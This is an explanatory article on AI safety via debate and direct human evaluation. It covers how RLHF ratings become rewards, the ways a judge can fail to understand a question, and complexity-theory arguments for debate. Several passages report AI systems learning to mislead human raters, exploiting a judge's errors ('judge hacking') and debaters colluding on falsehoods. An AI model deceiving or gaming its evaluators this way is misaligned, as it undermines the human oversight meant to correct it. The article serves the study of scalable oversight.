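# Debate and direct human evaluation when the judge does not understand the question

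## Direct human evaluation and debate

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, a field that aims to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

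Direct evaluation is the older alternative to debate. A person looks at the question and the answer and rates the answer, without anyone arguing for or against it. This works where people can recognise a good answer. Both methods are hard to apply when the judge has no view on the question and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one even if shown both.

### How ratings become rewards

Direct evaluation matters because developers train on it. The procedure has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave it an influential early form. They wanted to train systems for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can neither demonstrate it nor write down a formula for it. Their procedure ran in a loop:

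1. The system acts, and a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its scores until they predict the person's choices.
4. The system trains to earn the highest predicted score.

People taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by spending about an hour comparing pairs of video clips. Language models are trained in much the same way, except that raters compare two written answers.

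The reward model links scores to choices by a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The fitted gap r(A) − r(B) is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A, whether or not A is true. Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one and pick the false one 70% of the time because it reads better. The best fit then gives the false answer a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and training pushes the system towards it. If the raters have no idea which answer is true and split evenly, the lead is zero. The true answer then gets no extra reward for being true, and what the system learns depends on whatever else raters respond to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two likely candidates among the common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer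 fluent wrong answers.

Random errors do much less damage than systematic ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, and such errors shrink the measured gap between two answers without reversing it. Systematic errors are passed on to the model in training. It is hard to know how common they are because developers seldom report on their raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figure for how much raters agreed.

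*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of three rewards. The first is the reward developers want to give, for example for correctness. The second is the rating that a hurried human actually gives. The third is an automatic imitation of that rating, which the system is trained on. Each reward carries over the weaknesses of the one before it. In the paper's experiments, on small models of the time, training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

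Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a model, which makes ratings cheap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system being trained still learns to exploit its judge's systematic errors, and that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the system. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

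### Tasks people can do, check, or neither

Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. First are tasks people can do themselves, such as labelling a picture or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, which a system can learn by imitation. Next are tasks people cannot do but can check, such as the robot's backflip. Nobody could control an unfamiliar body joint by joint to perform one, but anyone can see whether it succeeded. RLHF was designed for this second kind of task.

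At the hardest level, people can neither do the task nor check the result. The behaviour may be too hard to follow without help, or the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to find. OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the examples of an agent working in a computer-security environment and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) places the full output of an autonomous AI agent at this level even for expert judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes the danger of a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny.

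An obvious remedy is to train a system that points out flaws as well as giving answers. But a claimed flaw may itself be hard to judge, and may have flaws of its own that somebody has to point out, and so on upwards. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by following this regress to its end, where competing systems keep attacking each other's arguments until the human has enough to decide. (The ladder has a counterpart in complexity theory, where debate between ideal players reaches far beyond the problems a judge could check alone.)

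The top rung, however, covers two different situations. If the human could follow the answer and merely missed the flaw, pointing it out reduces the task to something they can check. It is much less clear what pointing out the flaw achieves when the human could not follow the answer in the first place.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps:

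1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The debate serves to train the system that gives the answer, so once training is over, developers can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

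"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate over where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and the judge leans his way because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge might have been sure of Bali after Bob's first statement without having thought about passports.

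The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, temperatures or the time of year. The outcome of that line is evidence about all the others, assuming each side picked its strongest reply at every turn. This is also why a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, and why exposing one flaw in an opponent's case is enough, however many other points the opponent made. The holiday judge's task is easy because the judge lacks only facts and considerations, and each one makes sense as soon as a debater mentions it.

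The proposal rests on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies against a capable opponent will usually lose, and training should eliminate lying. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. It depends partly on the judge, because a refutation helps a debater win only if the judge recognises it as a refutation. A lie that is easy to refute before an expert can therefore be impossible to refute before a layperson.

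The zero-sum rule discourages debaters from colluding. If both were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could collude on consistent but false statements, since there is no independent test of honesty. The rule can still seem perverse because it trains systems to be convincing.

### Variants, and a comparison without an opponent

Later researchers have changed who chooses the answers and what the judge has to decide.

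| Format | Who chooses the answer | Who argues against it | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | The system under test, or a fixed list of options | Nobody | Whether an answer is right, or which one is |
| Consultancy | Experimenters, true or false at even odds | Nobody | Which of two answers is right |
| Open consultancy | The adviser | Nobody | Whether the adviser is right |
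| Debate with free sides | Each debater | The other debater, if they differ | Who said the most useful true thing |
| Debate with assigned sides | Experimenters, one true and one false | The other debater | Which of two answers is right |
| Open debate | One debater | The other debater, by assignment | Which of two answers is right |
| Proposer and critic | The proposer | The critic, who in some versions may agree | Whether the proposer is right |

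In the original design, debaters choose their own sides, so nobody has to lie and both may defend the same answer. For experiments, Irving and colleagues recommended assigning one honest debater and one liar, partly because human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. Assigned sides also make the judge's work easier in one respect, since the judge knows that exactly one of the two answers is true, whereas debaters who choose freely might both be wrong.

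The newest experiments tend to use a proposer and a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, which makes it more a checker than an advocate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained the two with opposing rewards. Their judge, a smaller language model, votes eight times on each answer. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Adding the critic reduced judge hacking compared with training on the judge's ratings alone.

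In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one of two answers, and the judge can question the adviser before deciding. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. The adviser may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges read equal amounts in both conditions. Consultancy is meant to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true from false and so train a system to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge, which describes much everyday chatbot use.

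An adviser who is wrong half the time is worse than most real ones, so beating one is a modest achievement for debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit on their own favourable result in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself. The judges, which were language models, found the adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Two years later, Elasky and colleagues found a similar result with newer models. A lone advocate made judges agree more often, whether or not its answer was correct.

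### Testing judges who do not know the answer

Testing whether a method helps judges who cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones requires someone in the experiment who can. The usual solution is sandwiching, a design the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, which uses a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. In the version described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), the non-experts use the method under test to try to get good behaviour from the model, and the experts check the result only at the end. If the method falls short, the researchers revise it and the non-experts try again. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by the remaining gap between what non-expert supervision achieves and what expert supervision would have achieved.

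Debate studies usually simplify this by replacing the experts with an answer key. Michael and colleagues also replaced the model with student debaters, who had read a short story that the judge had not. Each judge stated a probability before the debate began, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, which confirmed that the judges started out ignorant.

Sandwiching can only use questions that somebody can already answer, but the oversight methods it tests are ultimately meant for questions that nobody can. These experiments show how a judge performs when other people know more than the judge does. Applying the results to a gap between people and a much stronger machine is an extrapolation.

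### Three meanings of "useful"

The claim that debate is useful to a judge who does not understand the question can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The weakest standard is that a judge given one true answer and one false answer picks the true one more than half the time. The bar is higher when the answers are unbalanced. If a proposer is right in 70% of cases, a judge who always agrees scores 70%. Elasky and colleagues guard against this by scoring judges separately on right and wrong answers and averaging the two scores.

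A stricter test is whether the verdict is more accurate than direct evaluation by the same judge, which avoids crediting debate with what the judge already knew. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The low starting accuracy is partly a product of the design, which aimed for about half the judges to hold a mistaken belief about the general topic. The final accuracy is less than 8 points better than a coin flip, but more than 16 points better than the judges' own first answers. If a judge truly has no view, direct evaluation is a coin flip and the two tests are equivalent. They differ again if the judge professes no opinion but leans towards whichever answer sounds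 more assured.

In the most demanding sense, which concerns training, the verdict must reward true answers above every false answer that a trained model could find. Average accuracy cannot establish this. A judge who is right in 90% of debates passes both of the easier tests, but training amounts to a search for the other 10%. High accuracy is not strictly necessary either. If the truth won 55% of verdicts against every available false answer, a single verdict would be weak evidence, but the average reward would still favour the truth, and repeated judgments would average out the noise. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning instead of only withholding a reward that was due.

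## What it means to be unable to judge an answer

A judge who scores 50% when choosing between two answers may have no evidence, may have all the evidence but be unable to follow it, or may hold firm views that happen to be right half the time. Debate could help some of these judges a great deal and others not at all, so being unable to judge an answer needs a more precise definition than "the judge does not know".

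A judge who is unable to judge an answer meets two conditions. They have no view, meaning that they would bet on either answer at even odds. They also cannot discriminate, meaning that given the question, both answers and plenty of time, they would still pick the true answer only half the time. These conditions do not always occur together. Someone may say they have no opinion and still guess right 60% of the time because the true answer sounds vaguely familiar. Someone else may be confident and do worse than chance. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who were right 41% of the time before the debate rated their confidence, on average, at 58 on a scale from 0 to 100.

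### Five ways of not knowing

One way to sort these cases is by what the judge would need to answer correctly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments on human judges, defines the right answer in such cases as the one a person would give with their biases pointed out, access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. It lists four obstacles: bias, missing domain knowledge, limited capacity for thought, and questions whose correct answer varies between communities. For debate, it helps to divide domain knowledge further into facts, which a debater can state in a sentence, and concepts, which may take months to teach.

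| Obstacle | What the judge would need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Facts they have not seen | A coin toss that nobody reveals |
| Missing skill | The ability to reason from the facts to the answer | A novice watching professionals play Go |
| Missing concepts | The meaning of the terms | A non-programmer asked what a function returns |
| No standard of success | A way to tell a good result from a bad one | Choosing the best transit system for a city |
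| Confident false belief | To give up something they already believe | A person sure that supersonic airliners never flew |

### The coin that nobody reveals

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. Suppose both debaters saw it land and the judge did not. If it landed heads, the honest debater reports heads and the liar reports tails, and each claims to have seen it. If it landed tails, the judge hears the same two reports with the speakers swapped. The reports are equally likely either way, so they give the judge no reason to move from 50%. Hesitation might expose the liar, but training would soon remove it.

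A judge may understand a question but lack the evidence to answer it. Greater intelligence or more turns of debate would not help. The judge needs evidence that a liar cannot fake, and a very small amount can be enough. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel, and neither can lie about its colour. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

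For the coin question, the best outcome is for a debater to admit that the judge has no way to settle it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance, but only if they can defend the admission against an opponent. Without that condition, a debater could plead ignorance on every question and debate would be useless. Developers can count how often debaters admit ignorance, but it is much harder to count the cases in which a debater should have done so and the opponent failed to point that out.

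### Go, and a short computer program

A novice watching two professionals play Go has all the evidence, since every stone is on the board, and knows the rules, but lacks the skill to see why one move is better than another. An amateur can still estimate which professional is stronger by seeing who wins a single game. Irving and colleagues use this fact as a model for debate. The same amateur may be unable to say which moves were mistakes, even when reviewing the whole game. A judge can therefore reach a sound verdict on the outcome without understanding the reasons for it, as long as the game ends in a score the judge can count.

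Missing concepts cause a different problem. Suppose a non-programmer has to say what a Python function returns, and the function adds the numbers in "range(1, 5)". The natural reading is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. But a Python range stops before its second number, so the function returns 10. An honest debater can explain this in a sentence, and then the judge only needs to add.

The difficulty starts when the opponent insists that the range includes 5. The rule is a convention, so the judge cannot work out by reasoning who is right. They need to look it up or run the program. The missing concept has turned into missing evidence, and a judge with neither a manual nor a computer is back with the unrevealed coin. (Researchers have run small pilots with real non-programmers and harder functions.)

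### Not knowing what would count as success

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions designing the best transit system as a task that requires too much computation for a person. It is also unclear what "best" means. Two debaters could agree on every journey time, fare and construction cost and still recommend different systems. The judge may have no settled view on whether to save many commuters five minutes or to give a remote district its first bus. A debater can propose a standard, but the debate is then about that standard, and no score can settle it. Irving and colleagues worry that debate may fail for this reason even with unbiased judges, because their theoretical results may not apply if people cannot spell out their criteria for judgment.

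Sometimes a standard exists, but the judge does not share it. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The right amount may be half in one community and a different amount in another. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that researchers could find it by asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return. Asking how much most players return could give a different answer. A judge from elsewhere can learn such a standard as a fact. Where people disagree about the standard, the paper recommends that an AI system choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or leave the question for further human deliberation.

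### Judges who are confident and wrong

A judge with a false belief falls outside the strict definition because they have a view. Such judges matter because a group that averages 50% may include both well-informed and misinformed people. Carro and colleagues separated the two by asking first about a general topic, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed, and then about the narrower claim to be debated. Someone who thinks these airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

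After the debate, accuracy on the narrower claim rose from 20% to 44% among people who began with the false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who began with the true one. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the misinformed group had much more room to improve. In that group, 29% switched from the false claim to the true one and 4% switched the other way. Debate seems to have moved these judges in the right direction, but their final accuracy was still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

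In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. This is weak evidence about people who are wrong on the very claim under debate, because the sceptics were already right on 62% of the claims and their general outlook had lowered their accuracy by only about two points.

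Irving and colleagues give a reason to expect debate to work poorly when the judge holds a misconception. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Neither debater then has a reason to defend those premises, so the debate may never address the misconception.

### A layperson and a graduate science question

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts reached 34% accuracy after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant fields reached 65%.

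Web access gave the non-experts most of the evidence they could want, so the gap of 31 points must come largely from missing skills and concepts. Their score of 34% was only slightly above chance. A person who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score the same, and a person who could rule out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the rest would score 33%. The non-experts were also skilled people working outside their field, so a typical layperson would probably do worse.

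AI systems now answer such questions better than the experts did. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the Diamond subset, 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The page prints the 34% and 65% beside this result, but those figures are for the full set. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning it no longer separates the leading models. A person who asks one of these models a graduate science question outside their field already gets an answer they could not check in half an hour of searching.

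### Why one debate helps one judge and harms another

If the true side of a debate is more convincing 60% of the time, a judge with no view on the question can do no better than choose the more convincing side, which raises their accuracy from 50% to 60%.

A second judge is right 80% of the time without help, and the debate favours the truth 60% of the time. If the two are independent, the debate favours the truth just as often on questions this judge gets wrong as on questions they get right. The correct weight for a signal that is right with probability p is then the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.39 for the judge's own view and 0.41 for the debate. The judge's view therefore outweighs the debate whenever they disagree, so the debate never changes the verdict and accuracy stays at 80%. If the judge defers to the debate instead, accuracy falls to 60%. It would take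 four independent debates, all favouring the other answer, to outweigh the judge's own view.

This second judge can still use the debate to decide which questions need a closer look, even though it changes none of their verdicts. They are right in 86% of cases when the debate's outcome matches their view, which happens 56% of the time, and in 73% when it does not.

A third judge has a stock of false beliefs and is right only 20% of the time, but believes the figure is 80%.

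| Judge's accuracy alone | After weighing both signals by their believed reliability | After deferring to the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, and the judge knows it | 60% | 60% |
| 80%, and the judge knows it | 80% | 60% |
| 20%, but the judge believes 80% | 20% | 60% |

The informed judge loses 20 points by deferring, while the misinformed judge gains 40. Their situations look the same to the judges themselves, so without some outside record of how often they are right, neither can tell whether to defer.

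Real judges are more reliable on some questions than on others. Suppose the 80% judge is certain, and right, on 60 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 40. If the judge follows the debate only on those 40, accuracy rises to 84%. Debate can therefore help a fairly knowledgeable judge if they know when they are guessing.

Carro and colleagues found that the same debates had opposite effects on different language models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each began at about 85% accuracy. After the debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, although that fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72% to 48%. The debates also moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever general belief the researchers had instructed it to hold. Its accuracy went from 13% to 8% with a false belief and from 91% to 93% with a true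 one.

The drop in the smallest model's accuracy shows the limit of the arithmetic above, which treats the 60% as a property of the debate. How convincing the truth is depends on the judge, and the truth may win least often with the judges who most need help. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, only as an intuition, that debate amplifies the abilities of strong judges and the biases of weak ones, so there may be a threshold of judging ability below which it does harm. Elasky and colleagues found that a judge's general ability did not predict whether debate would help it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

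### Questions people can check and questions they cannot

A judge who can check an answer has grounds for rejecting a persuasive falsehood. Anyone who can add will reject the claim that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 is 12, however well a debater argues for it. When a judge cannot check the answer, they can resist one argument only by finding another more impressive. Even judges who start with a sound view sometimes abandon it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a lone adviser argued against their initial beliefs. Judges with mainstream views became more accurate after a debate, so the presence of an opponent seems to protect them from some of the adviser's influence.

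On a checkable question, the judge also has other sources of information. The person choosing a holiday could have looked up how long a passport takes, and the debate only saved them the search. On an uncheckable question, the judge learns nearly everything from the debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested this dependence by weakening their judge model. They expected it to rely more on what the debaters said and to gain more from extra turns, and it did. When the proposer could reply to the critic, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the standard judge was without the reply. Relying on the debaters also made the weakened judge easier to mislead. Without the reply, its verdicts tracked the truth much less closely than the standard judge's, and Kenton and colleagues describe it as easily swayed by the critic.

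People tend to discover mistakes on checkable questions, for example when the passport fails to arrive or the program crashes. A wrong verdict on an uncheckable question may go unnoticed, even after developers have trained a system on it. Some uncheckable questions become checkable later, because somebody may uncover the coin or run the experiment that settles a scientific dispute. Developers can then use these questions to measure how accurate their judges were. They cannot do this for questions that stay open, and the way a debate fails matters most for those questions. Irving and colleagues regard an honest admission of ignorance as a harmless failure and a successful lie as a potentially disastrous one.

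The fair baseline for checkable questions is direct evaluation by the same judge, ideally with the same amount of time. For uncheckable questions, almost any information would beat direct evaluation, so a lone adviser is the more informative baseline. It is also easy to measure the wrong ability. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between a judge model's ability to solve a task and its ability to mark someone else's solution. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles by itself, but that figure measures how hard the puzzles are. Elasky and colleagues use direct evaluation to measure how well the model recognises a correct solution.

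### Whether a judge ever understands nothing

No human judge fully meets the strict definition. Anyone who can follow a debate can notice when a debater contradicts an earlier statement, redo a sum, or see that a reply has avoided the question. Non-experts scored 9 percentage points above chance on GPQA, even though its questions were designed to be too hard for them. A judge comes closest to total helplessness when asked how an unrevealed coin landed, but that judge fully understands the question.

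A judge who understood nothing would have to judge answers by features such as length and tone. Partial understanding helps both honest and dishonest debaters persuade the judge, because an argument can sound plausible only to someone who understands part of it. The non-programmer answers 15 because they know what "range" means in English. Someone who could read none of the program would have picked 10 half the time.

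## How a judge can decide by checking one step

The argument for debate is that a judge who cannot assess a whole answer may still reach the right verdict, because the debaters narrow a large disagreement to a small one before the judge rules.

### One path through a large tree

The full justification for an answer forms a tree, with the answer at the top, the claims that support it one level below, and further claims supporting each of those. If every claim is supported by ten others, the sixth level down contains a million claims, far more than a judge could read.

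A debate covers only a few of these claims. Alice gives the ten claims that support her answer, and Bob attacks the one he believes is false. Alice supports that claim with ten more, Bob attacks one of those, and so on. After six rounds the judge has seen 60 claims and can decide the debate by checking only the last one Bob attacked.

One check is enough because if the answer is false but follows from the ten claims, at least one of those claims is false. Bob can attack that claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level, so he can keep the dispute on a false claim down to the last level. If the answer is true and Alice supports it only with true claims, she wins wherever Bob attacks.

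A long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before can take the same form. Irving and colleagues suggest stating the conclusion of the first half of the argument and then choosing which half to discuss. Ten halvings reduce a chain of a thousand steps to a single step.

Debaters also have to stand by what they have said. If Alice could change her supporting claims whenever Bob attacked one, she could always switch to a version he had not attacked. Irving and colleagues tested how much commitment matters in a small experiment where two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels in all. The honest program won 88.9% of games when its opponent had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the opponent won if the classifier made any mistake.

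### What the complexity classes mean

Irving and colleagues make this argument precise using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. They replace the human judge with a program H, which reads a question q and whatever the debaters have written, then accepts or rejects. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible".

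| Setting | Formula | Class | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | H(q) | P | The judge can work out the answer alone |
| Checking a shown answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | The judge can recognise a solution that someone else found |
| One claim and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Some claim survives every possible reply |
| Debate of polynomial length | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | A computer with a moderate amount of memory could find the answer, however long it took |

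The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". Alice's moves use ∃ because she needs only one good move at each turn, while Bob's use ∀ because her case must hold against any reply he could make. The formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win.

Sudoku illustrates the step from P to NP. A large puzzle may take a very long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. The holiday debate illustrates the next step, from NP to Σ₂P. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice wins only by naming the best one, because Bob would counter any other choice with a better one. The judge can therefore find the best destination in the world without seeing a list of destinations.

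PSPACE is thought to be much larger, although nobody has proved that it differs even from P. A program can reuse its memory, so it can run for a very long time with only a small amount. The class includes perfect play in any board game with a limit on the number of moves. It also includes simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, if the description of its state stays short.

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Their proof is short because it relies on a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of the kind in the last row of the table. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain that the idea behind the theorem is to keep halving the computation. A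 program whose entire state fits into 100 bits can pass through at most 2^100 states, about 10^30, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through the run. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice states the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step. The judge applies the program's rule once to see who is right.

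Halving in this form fails when the process involves chance. Irving and colleagues point out that a liar could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having each debater contribute a random number at every step and combining the numbers to determine what happens. They have to assume that small errors in the individual probabilities cannot add up to a large change in the answer.

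### Optimal play and a reliable judge

The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also allows a different judge for each problem. It therefore proves that a simple judge exists for every problem in PSPACE, but leaves open whether a human is such a judge. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. They do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, but take the theorem as a sign that human supervision need not limit a system's abilities.

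Training adds a difficulty because debaters may never learn a winning strategy, even when one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. It constructs cases in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a faultless judge. If the judge gives a wrong verdict in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers with occasional errors, k errors add only a little more than k mistakes. These worst cases don't show how a typical debate would go, but they do mean we can't assume that a judge who errs 1% of the time will produce a system that errs about 1% of the time.

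### Counting primes

An example from Irving and colleagues, given here with small numbers, shows how the method works. Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to 16. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The correct answer is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims there are seven, four of them between 1 and 8.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | True counts | Bob challenges |
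|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, gets 5, and rules against Alice. Apart from that division, the judge only had to confirm that Alice's counts for the two halves added up to her count for the whole.

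Alice could have hidden the error elsewhere, for example by claiming two primes in 13–14, and she would then have had to defend 14 as prime. As long as her total is too high and her counts add up, any range she has overcounted has at least one half that she has also overcounted, so Bob can follow the excess down to a single number. If she had claimed five primes in total, which is too few, Bob would have led her to a prime she had left out, such as 13, and the judge would have had to confirm that neither 2 nor 3 divides it.

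Doubling the range adds one round, so counting the primes up to 2^30, just over a billion, takes 30 rounds. The debaters' work grows much faster. Irving and colleagues cite a best known algorithm whose running time roughly doubles whenever the range quadruples. For a range of 2^100, the debaters need about 10^15 steps, while the judge follows 100 rounds and checks whether one number is prime. A computer can do that check quickly, though nobody could do it by hand. If Bob can name a factor, a single division is enough to show that the number is not prime.

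Bob has to know where the error is. If he had challenged the count for 1–8, which was correct, Alice could have defended it honestly and won with a false total. If only one half was wrong in each round and Bob guessed which one, he would reach the error in one of 16 debates on average. With a range of a billion, he would reach it in about one of a billion.

A verdict against Alice is therefore better founded than one in her favor. The judge rules against her only after confirming that one of her claims was false. A verdict in her favor establishes only that she was right about the number Bob picked, so the judge must also trust that Bob was able and willing to pick a wrong number if she gave one.

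### Why a novice can judge a game of Go

A novice who asks for the best move in a Go position cannot tell whether the answer is good. Irving and colleagues imagine that the answer comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays far better than any human. A second copy of AlphaZero can play the strongest reply it can find, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game. The novice then counts the score. The best move depends on the tree of all possible continuations, which nobody could examine, but the novice only has to score the end of one path through it.

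The novice can judge the game without following it, by checking each move against the rules in isolation and then looking at the final board. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) extends the comparison to any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and treats playing such a game as a debate about who wins it. AlphaZero's training worked this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that no human could have told the program which moves to make, but it could reach a superhuman level by playing itself because a computer can easily determine who has won.

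One game settles the question only if both players are perfect. If they are fallible but equally strong, the result is some evidence, and more games from the same position would provide more. If one player is much stronger, the result mostly reflects the difference in skill rather than the opening move.

In Go, both players also accept the scoring rules before they begin, and the finished board leaves little to interpret. Few real questions have this advantage. In a debate about a medical treatment or an economic policy, the judge has to rely on their own understanding to decide who won.

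### From sums to human judgment

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to questions that depend on human judgment, using the example of a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but paying experts to read a whole contract each time a model in training produces one would be far too expensive. In their protocol, one debater defends the contract step by step, and the other may dispute a single step. Human raters then judge only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

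Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits the judge has to read. Alice writes out a computation of m elementary steps, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads log₂(m) bits to find out which step Bob means and three more to check the step: its result and its two inputs. The total is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The calculation assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

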